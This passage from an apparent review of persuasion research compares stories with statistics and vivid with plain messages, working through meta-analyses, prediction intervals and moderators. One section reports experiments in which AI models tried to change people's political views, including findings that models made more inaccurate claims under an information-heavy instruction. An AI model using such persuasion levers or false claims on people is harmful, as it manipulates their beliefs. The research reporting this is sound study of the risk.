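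It is also unclear what the average measures. Blondé and Girandola counted twelve ways of making a message vivid, and some experiments compared testimonials or stories with statistics, which changes the evidence as well as its vividness. Testimonials were associated with larger effects on intention, but this finding is based on only five experiments, three of them from one article by Amos and Spears. *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, a study of terrorist propaganda, defines vividness more narrowly, as how specific a story is about people, their actions, the setting and the outcome. A meta-analysis restricted to one such definition would be easier to interpret, but it would include fewer experiments.

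About 81% of the samples were students, so the results may not hold for other adults. Blondé and Girandola found larger effects on intention among older participants, but this apparent influence of age is essentially the result of one experiment out of six. In that experiment, by de Wit, Das and Vet, participants averaged 38 years old and the effect was an extreme 2.22. In the other five, the average age was between 18 and 21.

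### What to expect from one new message

A writer deciding whether to make a particular leaflet vivid needs the prediction interval, which Blondé and Girandola did not report. Their published figures allow a rough calculation for attitude. A 95% confidence interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error of the average is:

SE ≈ (0.43 − 0.18) / 3.92 ≈ 0.064

Averaging 37 equally precise results divides their variance by 37. Squaring the standard error and multiplying by 37 therefore recovers the variance of a single result:

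total variance ≈ 37 × 0.064² ≈ 0.15

Multiplying by the I² of 74% removes the part that is sampling error:

τ² ≈ 0.74 × 0.15 ≈ 0.11

With 37 experiments the multiplier t is about 2.03, and the formula given earlier becomes:

0.31 ± 2.03 × √(0.11 + 0.064²) ≈ 0.31 ± 0.69

The interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.0. It is approximate because the experiments were not equally precise, and it is not corrected for publication bias. Still, it is wide enough that the average is a poor guide to any one message. The vivid version of a new leaflet could be much more persuasive than the plain version, or moderately less persuasive. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one in six is negative.

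Removing the outliers narrows the interval to about −0.3 to 0.6 and lowers its centre. About one in five true effects would then be below zero. On these figures, adding vivid detail is a reasonable bet, but a campaign would need several hundred readers per draft to test its own leaflet.

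## Stories against statistics: the overall result

A vivid message can be a story or a statistic, so a writer can't use the evidence on vividness to choose between them. Researchers have compared the two directly since at least the early 1980s. In an early meta-analysis, *Comparing the persuasiveness of narrative and statistical evidence using meta-analysis* (1997), Allen and Preiss averaged the results of 15 investigations and found that statistical messages were slightly more persuasive than stories (r = .101).

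The earlier lead did not appear in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence* (Xu, 2023), which pooled 65 comparisons from 50 studies with 13,113 participants. The average r was .016, with a confidence interval from −.014 to .045, which rules out an average advantage of .10 for either stories or statistics. There was no significant difference between the two for health topics or for other topics.

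An average near zero still allows large differences in particular cases. Xu's figures permit the same kind of rough calculation as the one for vividness. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about .015, and multiplying its square by 65 gives a total variance of about .015 for a single result. With around 200 people per comparison, sampling error accounts for about 1/200, or .005, of that. The remaining .010 is τ², so the prediction interval is:

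.016 ± 2.00 × √(.010 + .015²) ≈ .016 ± .20

The plausible range for the result of a new experiment is about −.18 to .22. This range is probably a little too wide, because the comparisons ranged from 20 to 1,270 people and the small ones add extra sampling error. But in a new experiment, either stories or statistics could plausibly be more persuasive by nearly twice the margin that Allen and Preiss found.

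### Why the verdict changed

Only ten of the studies that Xu lists as included appeared in 1997 or earlier, and nearly forty appeared later. The list therefore overlaps little with Allen and Preiss, and it probably leaves out some of their 15 investigations.

Fifteen investigations are also a weak basis for a conclusion. For the typical message choice that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed, the true effects had a standard deviation of roughly .13. If the difference between stories and statistics varied that much across the older experiments, and each experiment had about 100 participants, the confidence interval around Allen and Preiss's average would run from about .01 to .19. Some of the change may be due to chance in which experiments had been done by 1997.

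The topics also changed, with the later experiments covering organ donation, tanning beds, HPV vaccination, carbon storage in China and food safety after radioactive contamination. Xu found that stories had a significant advantage in health messages urging prevention, so more experiments on such messages would move the average towards stories. On health topics, the result also depended on whether the participants were students.

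I would not put much weight on the prevention result alone.

This result comes from a subgroup, which has fewer comparisons than the full set. A reviewer who tests several subgroups will also often find a difference by chance. With five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23%.

Another possible reason is the mix of outcomes. The studies in Xu's list measured different things, including belief change, risk perception, intentions to get vaccinated, which health messages people chose to read and, in one master's thesis, whether programme notes affected enjoyment. The mix matters if statistics have more effect on beliefs and attitudes while stories have more effect on intentions, as Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015) found in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*. Suppose statistics led by r = .10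 on beliefs and attitudes, and stories led by the same amount on intentions. If nine in ten results concerned beliefs or attitudes, statistics would lead by .08 overall. If the results were evenly split, the average difference would be zero, with no change in how people respond to evidence.

The "statistical" messages also differed, and some of the titles in Xu's list describe loose comparisons. Rook (1987) compared case histories with "abstract information", which need not contain a number, and Bekalu and colleagues (2018) compared narrative with "non-narrative" health messages. The messages on the other side of the comparison varied just as much. Ahn and colleagues (2019) conveyed the calories in unhealthy snacks through haptic feedback, which people feel by touch. This is very different from a story like Joan's.

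Even messages with real numbers vary in strength. If the California study had found falling grades in 3% of drug users instead of 90%, the statistic would have supported the claim poorly, but Joan's story would have been the same. Experimenters often make up their figures, so an average over their messages partly reflects how impressive those figures were.

### Thirty reviews and many small experiments

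*The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) examined 30 systematic reviews and found an overall advantage for narratives. The evidence was mixed when narratives were compared with statistics, and the advantage was clearer against other controls.

Ma and Nan report one exception: patients' stories aided medical decision-making more than statistics did. Someone choosing between two treatments may want to know what each is like to live with, and they can learn that better from another patient than from a survival rate. But helping patients decide is different from persuading them to make a particular choice, so this finding may not apply to persuasion. The thirty reviews are also far from independent, because reviews of the same question use many of the same experiments. Their quality varied, although the recent ones were better.

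*Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (Sun, Li and Wang, 2025) examined the individual effects behind 17 meta-analyses published between 1997 and 2023. It analysed how those effects were distributed and the statistical power of the original studies, meaning their chance of detecting a real effect.

Low statistical power is a problem across persuasion research, including the vividness experiments. In the studies that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed, the median sample was 161 people, which gives only about a 24% chance of detecting an r of .10. With that sample, the observed r would have to reach about .155 to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate a true effect of .10 by at least half. Careful researchers can therefore find a significant advantage for stories in one study and for statistics in another. Detecting an effect as small as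 Xu's average effect would take more than 30,000 people, over twice the number in the whole meta-analysis.

### How much the choice matters

O'Keefe and Hoeken argue more broadly from results like these that choices about a message's form make little difference to how persuasive it is, and that the difference is not reliably in the same direction from one case to the next. To show how small their typical effect is, they compare it with IQ scores, where an r of .10 would be a gap of three points, such as 133 against 136. This effect is the difference between two messages, which can be tiny even when both work well.

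In O'Keefe and Hoeken's figures, narratives had a statistically significant advantage over non-narrative messages under six conditions, including when the message was in print. But the average advantage in print was only .055, and the prediction interval reached down to −.127, so a new study could find a disadvantage larger than the average advantage. The same was true of the other five conditions. O'Keefe and Hoeken still advise people to choose the form that does better on average, because small gains can matter in a close election or a very large campaign, but they don't think an adviser should promise much.

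Someone who favors more specific advice could reply that an average across unlike situations is bound to be small and unstable. Stories may persuade better when people feel personally threatened, and statistics when they don't. A writer who knew which condition mattered could then choose well, even if the overall average difference were zero.

O'Keefe and Hoeken's evidence against this is less complete than it looks. They examined pairs of moderators as well as single ones, and 211 of the 214 prediction intervals for pairs included both positive and negative values. But half of these intervals (107) came from research on one message choice, whether to describe an identifiable victim, and many of the pairs reused the same experiments. Only half of the 30 message choices had enough data to examine even one moderator. For stories against statistics, they relied on Allen and Preiss's data, which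 contain 15 effects. They required at least ten effects in a subgroup, so they could not compare the conditions that favour stories with those that favour statistics.

Their test is also hard to pass. Suppose τ is roughly .10, as in Xu's data, the overall average is zero, and a moderator splits the situations into two equal groups and explains half of the real variation. Stories would lead by about .07 in one group and statistics by about .07 in the other. The prediction interval in the first group would run from about −.07 to .21, which includes zero, so the moderator would fail the test. Yet a writer who used it would pick the weaker message about 16% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

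So a moderator could be very useful without making the outcome certain, but the ones researchers have examined are much less useful than that. Even when O'Keefe and Hoeken picked the condition with the most consistent results for each message choice, the median width of the prediction interval fell only from .52 to .40. Picking the condition with the largest average effect typically added only .06 to r.

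Research on another message choice, whether to stress gains or losses, has also been discouraging. In 1997 Rothman and Salovey proposed that messages about gains work better for preventing disease and messages about losses work better for detecting it. The evidence for this is mixed. Researchers later suggested that the effect depends on how risky people think the behaviour is, but the evidence for that is mixed too. Research on Xu's finding about prevention messages is at an earlier stage.

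### Information and storytelling in conversations with AI

Part of the inconsistency may arise because most experimenters write only one message of each kind. O'Keefe and Hoeken liken this to comparing one man with one woman to learn how men and women differ. Argyle et al. (2025) point out that using large language models to write a new message for every participant helps separate the effects of a persuasive strategy from those of a particular message's incidental features.

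*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 76,977 adults in the UK in total. Most of them had a conversation with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions, such as that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group chatted about something non-political, such as dogs or office work.

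For each persuasive conversation, the researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was for the model to be as persuasive as it could. The information instruction was to lead with facts, studies and expert opinions that the person probably hadn't heard, and to build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion. The storytelling instruction was to begin with a short story about someone the model had supposedly talked to online, add emotional details, ask about the person's own experiences and work relevant facts into the stories.

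The table gives the effects relative to the basic instruction, in points on the 100-point scale, and the average number of checkable factual claims the models made per conversation.

| Conversations | Information: effect | Storytelling: effect | Information: claims | Storytelling: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first conversation | +1.41 | −0.64 | 8.9 | 2.5 |
| Study 1, second conversation | +2.65 | +0.75 | 8.0 | 2.2 |
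| Study 2 | +2.05 | +0.32 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Study 3 | +2.81 | −0.80 | 21.8 | 6.9 |
| Weighted average | +2.29 | −0.02 | – | – |

Information moved people more than storytelling did every time, by between 1.7 and 3.6 points. Storytelling still worked about as well as the basic instruction, which moved people by 8.34 points compared with the control group. Information moved them by 10.60 points.

This result is more consistent than those of the older experiments, but the difference between stories and statistics is not large. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, a gap of 2.3 points would be a d of about 0.09, or an r of less than .05. The result is also consistent partly because it averages over hundreds of positions. Stories could have done better on some of them without changing the overall result, so a campaigner can't use the table to predict what would happen on one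 particular issue.

The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate stories from statistics, because the storytelling conversations contained facts, and the information conversations could include expert opinions and analogies as well as numbers. The conversations differed most clearly in how much information they contained. Across the eight instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that current models persuade best when they supply a lot of information.

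The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Another instruction told the models to show that other people agreed with the position. In Study 3, conversations under this instruction contained about 12 claims each, compared with 4.3 under the basic instruction, but were 0.91 points less persuasive. Facts about what other people think may do little to persuade, even in large numbers.

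Under the information instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The errors don't seem to explain the persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it did not become significantly more persuasive.

A conversation with an AI system also probably favours information over stories more than a leaflet does. Someone who objects to net zero can explain why and get a fact about heating bills in reply, whereas a leaflet's writer has to guess the objection. Stories may be less persuasive in this format, because an AI system has no experiences of its own and its anecdote about someone it met online isn't very credible. A patient or former employee telling their own story could be more persuasive.

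Hackenburg and colleagues tested fixed messages of about 200 words, and found that conversations with the same models were 41% more persuasive in one study and 52% more in another. But they compared the eight strategies only in conversation, so their results don't show that a page of facts would persuade people more than a page containing a story. Later work suggests that the conversational format is itself persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

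The information instruction has not had an advantage with every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction in two experiments with 19,145 people, on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. Overall, it did no better than a plain instruction to persuade. The table shows how many percentage points each model in the second experiment changed the share of people taking its side.

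| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with their uncertainty. The loss for GPT-5 is more convincing, because GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Chen and colleagues also used a model to rate the content of each conversation. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not change attitudes more than others, but those that suggested a concrete action changed them considerably more. These are only correlations, and the persuading model may have suggested action mainly to people who were already being persuaded. The experiments covered only two issues and did not instruct the models to tell stories, so they don't show whether stories would have worked better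 than information.

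## Whether statistics move beliefs and stories move intentions

A popular summary of this research is that statistics change what people believe while stories change what they plan to do. The main evidence is the meta-analysis *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, which compared the two kinds of evidence separately for each outcome. It found that statistics had a stronger effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had a stronger effect on intentions. It advises health campaigners to choose the kind of evidence that suits the outcome they want.

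The split is compatible with Xu's overall difference of almost zero, but it fits less well with O'Keefe's finding that it hardly matters which outcome is measured.

A comparison between outcomes is also weaker evidence than a comparison between messages. Experimenters randomly assign people to messages, but whether an experiment measures beliefs or intentions isn't random. If experimenters mostly ask about beliefs when the topic is crime and about intentions when it is a vaccine, then stories may change intentions more than statistics do because stories suit vaccines. For example, Baesler and Burgoon found in *The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change* that statistics persuaded people more than stories did, but they measured only beliefs, so their experiment can't show which would have changed intentions more.

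Measuring several outcomes in the same people avoids this problem. Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues did this in *The effects of narrative versus non-narrative information in school health education* (2015), with 296 Dutch students aged 11 to 14 at the two lowest levels of secondary school. Half of the classes got an existing booklet on alcohol, which explained in general terms that drinkers become more daring, lose control of their movements and are more likely to fall. The others got the same information as stories. In one, a boy called Patrick drinks several cans of beer in a park, walks along the back of a bench and falls off.

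Both booklets had the same immediate effects on knowledge and attitude, and neither affected intention. The researchers had expected the plain booklet to do better on knowledge and the one with stories to do better on attitude and intention.

This is an imperfect test of the split because the plain booklet gave explanations, not statistics. The researchers also assigned booklets to whole classes, of which there were only 27, so the results are less precise than the number of students suggests. About 69% of the students who finished the study had never drunk alcohol, and if few of them planned to start, neither booklet could have lowered their intentions much. But *Gezondheidsvoorlichting over alcohol en tabak aan laaggeletterde adolescenten*, an overview of eight school experiments by the same team, reports largely identical results for informational and narrative versions, in print and on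 video, and no effects on intention. Adding testimonials from adolescents to the informational versions made no difference either.

### The matching explanation

*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* explains the split as a match between the evidence and the outcome. The explanation has three premises:

1. Statistics mainly produce thoughts, while stories mainly produce feelings.
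2. Beliefs and attitudes depend mainly on thoughts, while intentions depend more on feelings.
3. Evidence has the most effect on outcomes that depend on the kind of response it produces.

The first premise is partly right. In *Assessing emotions conveyed and elicited by patient narratives*, 85.7% of people who read a patient's story centred on relief said they would definitely take a bowel cancer screening test, compared with 51.4% of those who read no story. These percentages fit groups of about 35 people, so the difference may be 30 people against 18. Relief may well have contributed, but a comparison with no story can't separate its effect from the effect of whatever readers learned about the test. Joan's story also gives readers something to think about, and statistics can produce strong feelings, for example when people look up the survival rate for their own diagnosis.

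Stories also change beliefs. Braddock and Dillard found that stories had the same average effect on beliefs as on intentions, although many of their comparisons were with no message at all. *Perceptions of Ethnic Minority Discrimination* (Sønderskov, Dinesen and Vandeweerdt, 2025) compared a story with statistical evidence more directly, and found that one account of a Lebanese teenager whom an employer had rejected could persuade people that discrimination was common as effectively as a comprehensive audit study. The audit study is much stronger evidence of how common discrimination is, because in such studies researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnicity.

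*ARGUS* (2026) reports similar evidence from outside the laboratory, based on 963,253 comments from an online forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Among comments of the same length, the most story-like had about 57% higher odds of earning a delta than the least story-like. If 2% of the least story-like comments earned one, about 3% of the most story-like would. The story form may not explain the difference, because people who tell a story may also have first-hand knowledge of the subject. But changing one's view is closer to changing a belief than to forming an intention, so if statistics moved beliefs and stories moved only intentions, the more story-like comments should not have done better.

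The second premise is the weakest. Many psychologists who study health behaviour think that attitudes help to cause intentions. In a model that Hoeken and den Ouden (2019) describe in *Narrative Health Communication*, a person's intention depends on her attitude to the behaviour, whether she thinks other people approve of it, and whether she thinks she can do it (self-efficacy). The last two are beliefs. Experiments support the model. According to *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions* (2015), experimenters who changed people's attitudes also changed their intentions, by an average d of 0.50. Changing what people thought others approved of changed intentions by an average of 0.41, and changing self-efficacy changed them by 0.50.

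So if statistics improve attitudes more than stories do, they should also have some advantage in changing intentions. Stories could still change intentions more if they raised self-efficacy more or worked directly through feeling. That is possible, but it is a more specific claim than that intentions are emotional.

Attitudes, too, involve feelings as well as thoughts. Someone who rates trying crack as "very bad" may be expressing fear or relying on what she knows about addiction. Researchers often ask whether a behaviour would be useful and also whether it would be pleasant, which is mostly a question about feelings.

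*The impact of supplementary narrative-based information on colorectal cancer screening beliefs* shows which beliefs and feelings were associated with the intention to take a home test for bowel cancer among 1,157 people.

| Measure | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | .40 |
| Peace of mind | .38 |
| Symptom absence | −.34 |
| Response efficacy (whether the test works) | .29 |
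| Disgust | −.25 |
| Perceived vulnerability | .23 |

Disgust is fifth of six in this table, but it should be near the top if intention depended mainly on feelings. Peace of mind is harder to classify because it is partly a feeling and partly a belief about what the test will do.

Half of the participants in that study had received a patient-story leaflet along with the standard information. They were slightly more likely to say they would definitely take the test (73.6% against 68.6%), and the difference in average intention was barely significant (p = .048). The gain in behaviour would probably be smaller, since Hoeken and den Ouden cite a finding that people act on their health intentions only 53% of the time. At that rate, if five more people per hundred intended to take the test, two or three more would take it.

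A simpler explanation for the pattern behind the third premise is that each kind of message may have more effect on answers to questions that resemble it. Someone who has just read that half of the crack users left school can use that figure to answer a question about how many crack users drop out, but Joan's story doesn't contain the answer. An intention question is about what one person would do if a friend offered her drugs, which is closer to Joan's story.

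An experimenter could test this by asking a belief question that the story answers and the statistics don't, such as whether a straight-A student could be in jail within a year of starting crack. If the matching explanation is right, the statistics should still do better because the question is about a belief, whereas the story should do better if the advantage comes from content.

### How stories might persuade

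Researchers have proposed several ways in which stories persuade, and most of them would change beliefs as well as intentions.

The best known is transportation, the experience of becoming lost in a story. Green and Brock, quoted by Hoeken and den Ouden, define it as "an integrative melding of attention, imagery, and feelings". *Effects of rhetorical devices on audience responses with online videos* summarises the theory's three reasons why transported people change their beliefs about the real world: they object less, the events seem real to them, and they respond with strong feelings. For example, someone absorbed in a story about an air crash may come to believe that flying is less safe, and that change in belief may be what puts her off booking a flight.

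Stories may also reduce counterarguing, or thinking of objections to a message. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) explains that people tend to resist when they feel a message is pushing them to change. A leaflet that lists reasons to stop smoking makes its purpose obvious, and a smoker may object to each reason as he reads it. He is less likely to notice that a story is trying to persuade him, and stopping to argue would spoil his enjoyment. He may also accept something from a character he likes and trusts that he would have disputed in a leaflet. But if he stops objecting to the claim that smoking will harm him, he should be more likely to believe it, so reducing counterarguing should also change beliefs.

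The evidence on whether stories correct false beliefs is inconclusive, according to the review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*. Some of the experiments that found no effect used short social-media messages, which may not give readers enough time to become absorbed. Many of those that found an effect compared the story with no correction at all, so they don't show that the story form helped.

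A third possibility is that stories may be easier to understand and remember than arguments because people have followed stories all their lives. This could matter most for people who struggle with health information. Hoeken and den Ouden describe printed health messages for Dutch truck drivers that left out a premise, which the drivers had to work out before they could judge the argument. But a message that people understand and remember better should have more effect on what they know and believe, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect stories to strengthen only intentions.

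Such a gain most likely comes from identification, in which the audience shares a character's feelings, point of view and goals. The character can also be a role model. A man who reads about someone like himself booking a vaccination may decide to do the same without changing his mind about how dangerous the disease is. But he may have learned that booking is easy or that men like him get vaccinated, which are also beliefs. A researcher who asks only about the disease will see a change in intention and no change in belief.

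Identification with a character doesn't have to affect intentions more than attitudes. *When Fiction Confronts Prejudice* (Igartua, 2026) studies short stories in which a character answers a rumour about immigrants with either statistics or personal experience. It predicts that personal experience will affect both attitudes and intentions by making readers identify with the character.

A story could also change intentions through feeling alone when the audience already accepts the facts. Most smokers know that smoking causes cancer, so neither a story nor a statistic can strengthen that belief much, but a story about a smoker's last months with his children might still make them want to quit. Stories would then appear to change only intentions, even though the same story might also change beliefs in an audience that doubted the danger.

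### Perceived risk and hepatitis B

de Wit, Das and Vet (2008), in *What works best*, tested a story against statistics on a decision with serious consequences. They recruited 118 men through various websites. All of them had sex with men and were at risk of infection with the hepatitis B virus, which a vaccine can prevent. The researchers randomly assigned each man to one of four conditions:

- a personal account, which was the narrative evidence
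- figures on how common the infection was, which were the statistical evidence
- a bare statement that the risk was higher, with no evidence
- no information about the risk

The men who read the personal account reported the highest personal risk of infection and the strongest intention to get vaccinated. A statistical analysis suggested that the account strengthened their intentions by raising their perceived risk. This doesn't fit the matching explanation, because the story seems to have affected intention through a judgement about the facts.

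De Wit, Das and Vet suggest that the account worked because it produced less defensiveness. A man who thinks of himself as careful may dislike being told that he is at risk, and look for a reason why the warning doesn't apply to him. He can easily accept the figures and still assume that the infected men were less careful than he is. That is harder to assume about a particular man who took the same precautions he does.

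The experiment had only about 30 men per condition, so its results are imprecise. Blondé and Girandola's figure for its effect on intention, a d of 2.22, is also hard to believe. It would mean that a random man from the more persuaded group had a stronger intention than a random man from the other group about 94% of the time. The figure could come from an error in the conversion. For example, with groups of this size, mistaking the standard error of a group's average for its standard deviation would make an effect of about 0.4 appear as 2.22.

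Another weakness of the analysis of perceived risk is that the researchers randomly assigned the messages but not how much risk the men perceived. If a sympathetic character made a man want the vaccine, he might then have rated his risk as high to justify that wish. The results would look the same as if his perceived risk had caused his intention.

### Whether perceived risk is a belief

Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern across experiments on environmental messages. Stories raised both risk perception and intention, and their effect on risk perception was larger when they were on video. The effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on the conditions, and was larger when the message was about the local area. Statistical messages also raised risk perception and intention when they were explicit.

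The table shows which kind of evidence had the advantage in each of these works. A dash means the reported results don't include that outcome separately.

| Work | Belief | Risk perception | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* | Statistics | – | Statistics | Stories |
| de Wit and colleagues | – | Stories | – | Stories |
| Choi and colleagues | – | Stories | Statistics, under some conditions | Stories |

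Whether the table contradicts the popular summary depends on whether risk perception counts as a belief. Choi and colleagues treat it as a separate outcome, in which case nothing in the table contradicts the summary. Brewer (2007), a meta-analysis of research on vaccination, defines risk perceptions as "beliefs about potential harm". By that definition, stories influenced a belief more than statistics did in both of the last two rows, and the summary is wrong about the kind of belief that matters most in a warning.

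Whether a reviewer groups perceived risk with other beliefs could change the result of a meta-analysis. Suppose statistics lead by an average r of .10 in eight experiments on other beliefs, and stories lead by .10 in four experiments on perceived risk. A reviewer who kept the two groups separate would report that statistics are better at changing beliefs. One who combined them, weighting each experiment equally, would report a lead for statistics of only about .03 from the same data.

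It would be better to look at what the experimenters asked. *The narrative bias revisited* notes that researchers have measured the influence of stories in several ways, including subjective probability, perceived risk and actual decisions. It lists the hepatitis experiment among those that asked people to judge how likely an event was. A judgement of likelihood is a belief, unlike worry, so the hepatitis result is evidence against the popular summary, but it comes from one small experiment. The result for environmental messages is evidence against the summary only to the extent that the experimenters asked about likelihood or severity rather than worry.

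Even two questions about likelihood can measure different beliefs. A man might accept that one in ten unvaccinated men like him will catch hepatitis B and still put his own chance at one in a hundred. Better statistics could correct only the first estimate, while a story about someone like him might change only the second. The experimenter's choice of question could therefore determine whether statistics or stories appear to change beliefs.

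## Threat, personal stake and distance

The men in the hepatitis experiment faced a serious disease they could catch, which may be why the personal account persuaded them. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers and found that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when the threat was severe, the issue concerned health, or the readers themselves were affected. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the issue was unrelated to health, or other people were affected.

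These conditions tend to occur together. An experiment on cancer screening usually involves a severe threat, a health topic and the reader's own body, so comparing it with an experiment on tuition fees can't show which of the three mattered. The result for health is also in doubt, because Xu's later meta-analysis found no overall advantage for stories on health topics.

Freling and colleagues explain the pattern by emotional engagement. A frightened reader is less likely than a calm one to ask how typical one person's experience is, so the anecdote seems stronger than it should. One of the researchers said in a university news release that people become "surprisingly irrational when choosing for self" (Booth, 2020, *UTA study*). Anecdotes may also weaken critical reading directly. *Narrative visualizations*, a paper on communicating risk, cites a finding that people were less likely to notice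 flawed conclusions in media reports of science when the reports contained anecdotes.

### Following a colleague's advice

*Involved but Inaccurate* (Freling, Saini and Yang, 2014) tested the emotional explanation in experiments where an anecdote and a statistic pointed in opposite directions. In one of them, 199 students imagined a work trip to a country with a stomach virus and chose between two drugs. Drug X had worked for 85% of people who tried it and Drug Y for 70%, but a co-worker had found that X did nothing and Y cured him. Each student read that 2, 22 or 62 of about 100 colleagues on the same trip had caught the virus. Some of those who read "22" also had to give reasons for their choice.

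Another experiment, with 293 online participants, used the same design for car insurance. Customer satisfaction was 90% for one company and 65% for the other, but a colleague had had a bad experience with the higher-rated one. The experiment varied the risk by ranking the city 97th, 48th or 2nd out of 100 for car accidents.

| Risk | Followed colleague on insurance | Followed co-worker on drug | Emotional engagement in drug choice (1–7) |
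|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38% | 27% | 2.94 |
| Medium | 49% | 35% | 3.96 |
| High | 50% | 42% | 3.96 |
| Medium, had to give reasons | 36% | 15% | 3.32 |

More people followed the anecdote when the risk of catching the virus was high, although that was when following it was most harmful. Following it meant choosing Drug Y over Drug X, which adds about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of an uncured illness if 2% of travellers catch the virus, and about 9 points if 62% do.

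With 50 to 75 people per group, neither increase from low to high risk is statistically reliable by itself. But increases also appeared in two further experiments with the drug choice, on 283 and 171 students. A rough pooling of all four experiments, assuming equal groups, gives a rise of about 14 percentage points (confidence interval about 7 to 21). In the two further experiments, almost all of the rise came from "holistic" thinkers, who pay more attention to context. The rise was only one or two points among "analytic" thinkers, who consider things separately from their context.

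The evidence about emotion is weaker. When 62 colleagues had caught the virus instead of 22, the students were no more engaged, though slightly more of them followed the co-worker. The researchers also did not randomly assign engagement, a weakness that also applies to perceived risk in the hepatitis experiment. The evidence that careful thought weakens anecdotes is stronger, because having to give reasons cut the share of students who followed the co-worker from 35% to 15%.

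None of these experiments varied how severe the harm was. The virus always caused mild symptoms and a few days of diarrhoea, and only the chance of catching it changed. The experiments therefore can't directly explain why anecdotes did better for severe threats in the meta-analysis. Freling, Saini and Yang suggest that a likelier event feels psychologically closer, which makes their results relevant to a different theory.

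### Near and distant events

Construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, holds that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near events in concrete ones. For example, someone who is moving to a new flat next year may think of it as starting a new life, but by the day before the move they are thinking about packing and carrying boxes. An event can be distant in time, place, social connection or likelihood, so a very unlikely accident is distant in one sense even if it would happen tomorrow.

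Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus (2024), in *How the persuasiveness of statistical evidence compared to personal testimonials depends on…*, used this theory to predict when stories would persuade better than statistics. A story about one person is more concrete than a statistic about thousands. If people are more easily persuaded by information that matches how concretely they are already thinking, stories should work better for near issues and statistics for distant ones. A reviewer objected that a statistic can be concrete too, since 25% means one person in four. The researchers replied that it is still more abstract than a single case.

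They tested the prediction in Germany. In one experiment, 394 people read an appeal for holiday homes for children with cancer in either Germany or Japan. The story version introduced a four-year-old girl, and the statistical version gave the number of new childhood cancer cases each year. In another, 681 students read a recommendation to look into disability insurance either this month or next year. The table gives the average intention to donate or to follow the recommendation, on a seven-point scale.

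| Message | Story | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Donation, Germany (near) | 3.00 | 2.63 |
| Donation, Japan (distant) | 1.99 | 2.20 |
| Insurance, this month (near) | 4.00 | 3.76 |
| Insurance, next year (distant) | 3.71 | 4.02 |

The story did better in both near conditions and the statistic in both distant ones. None of these four gaps is statistically significant at the 5% level, and all are small (d = 0.12 to 0.19 in the unadjusted data). But the theory predicts that the gap should change with distance, and it did in both experiments (p = .034 and .030).

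Those two results depend on adjusting for whether people had donated to a cancer project before and for the students' income. Without the adjustments, the p-values are .095 and .063. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus justify adjusting partly because these characteristics differed across the groups, which they could only have known after collecting the data. But they report both versions, and combining the two unadjusted results gives a p-value of about .01. The pattern is probably real, though small.

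It is less clear that distance caused this result. German readers may have identified more with a girl from Munich than with one from Japan, which would help the story in the near condition for a reason other than distance. The insurance experiment avoids this problem, but it changed only the deadline for looking into insurance. The possible harm, becoming permanently unable to work, was equally distant in both versions.

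The remaining experiment measured how people thought instead of changing the distance. Before reading a message about vaccination against a disease spread by ticks, 267 students rated whether tick bites brought to mind "concrete details" or what the danger "could mean for me in general". Among those who thought fairly concretely, intention to get vaccinated was about 1.2 points higher on a nine-point scale after the story than after statistics. Among those who thought fairly abstractly, it was about 0.8 points higher after statistics. These gaps are much larger than those in the other two experiments. But someone who thinks about what tick bites could mean "for me" may simply feel more personally involved, and based on the meta-analysis, the story should then do better, not worse.

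### Earlier tests of the prediction

In *Temporal Framing Effects Differ for Narrative Versus Non-Narrative Messages*, Kim and Nan (2016) gave 416 students a message, with or without a story, about either the short-term or the long-term benefits of vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. The story version worked better when it described short-term benefits, while timing made no reliable difference to the version without a story. This partly fits the prediction, but the test was weak because readers barely noticed the difference in timing. They rated the short-term messages 3.54 for focus on short-term benefits and the long-term messages 3.34.

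Ma and Nan's 2018 experiment fits the prediction less well. They asked 281 nonsmoking students to imagine that either their best friend or an average student smoked. The story should have worked better for the best friend, who is socially closer, but it produced less favourable attitudes towards the friend's quitting than the non-narrative message did. For the average student, attitudes did not differ between the two messages. Intentions to persuade the smoker to quit did not differ either.

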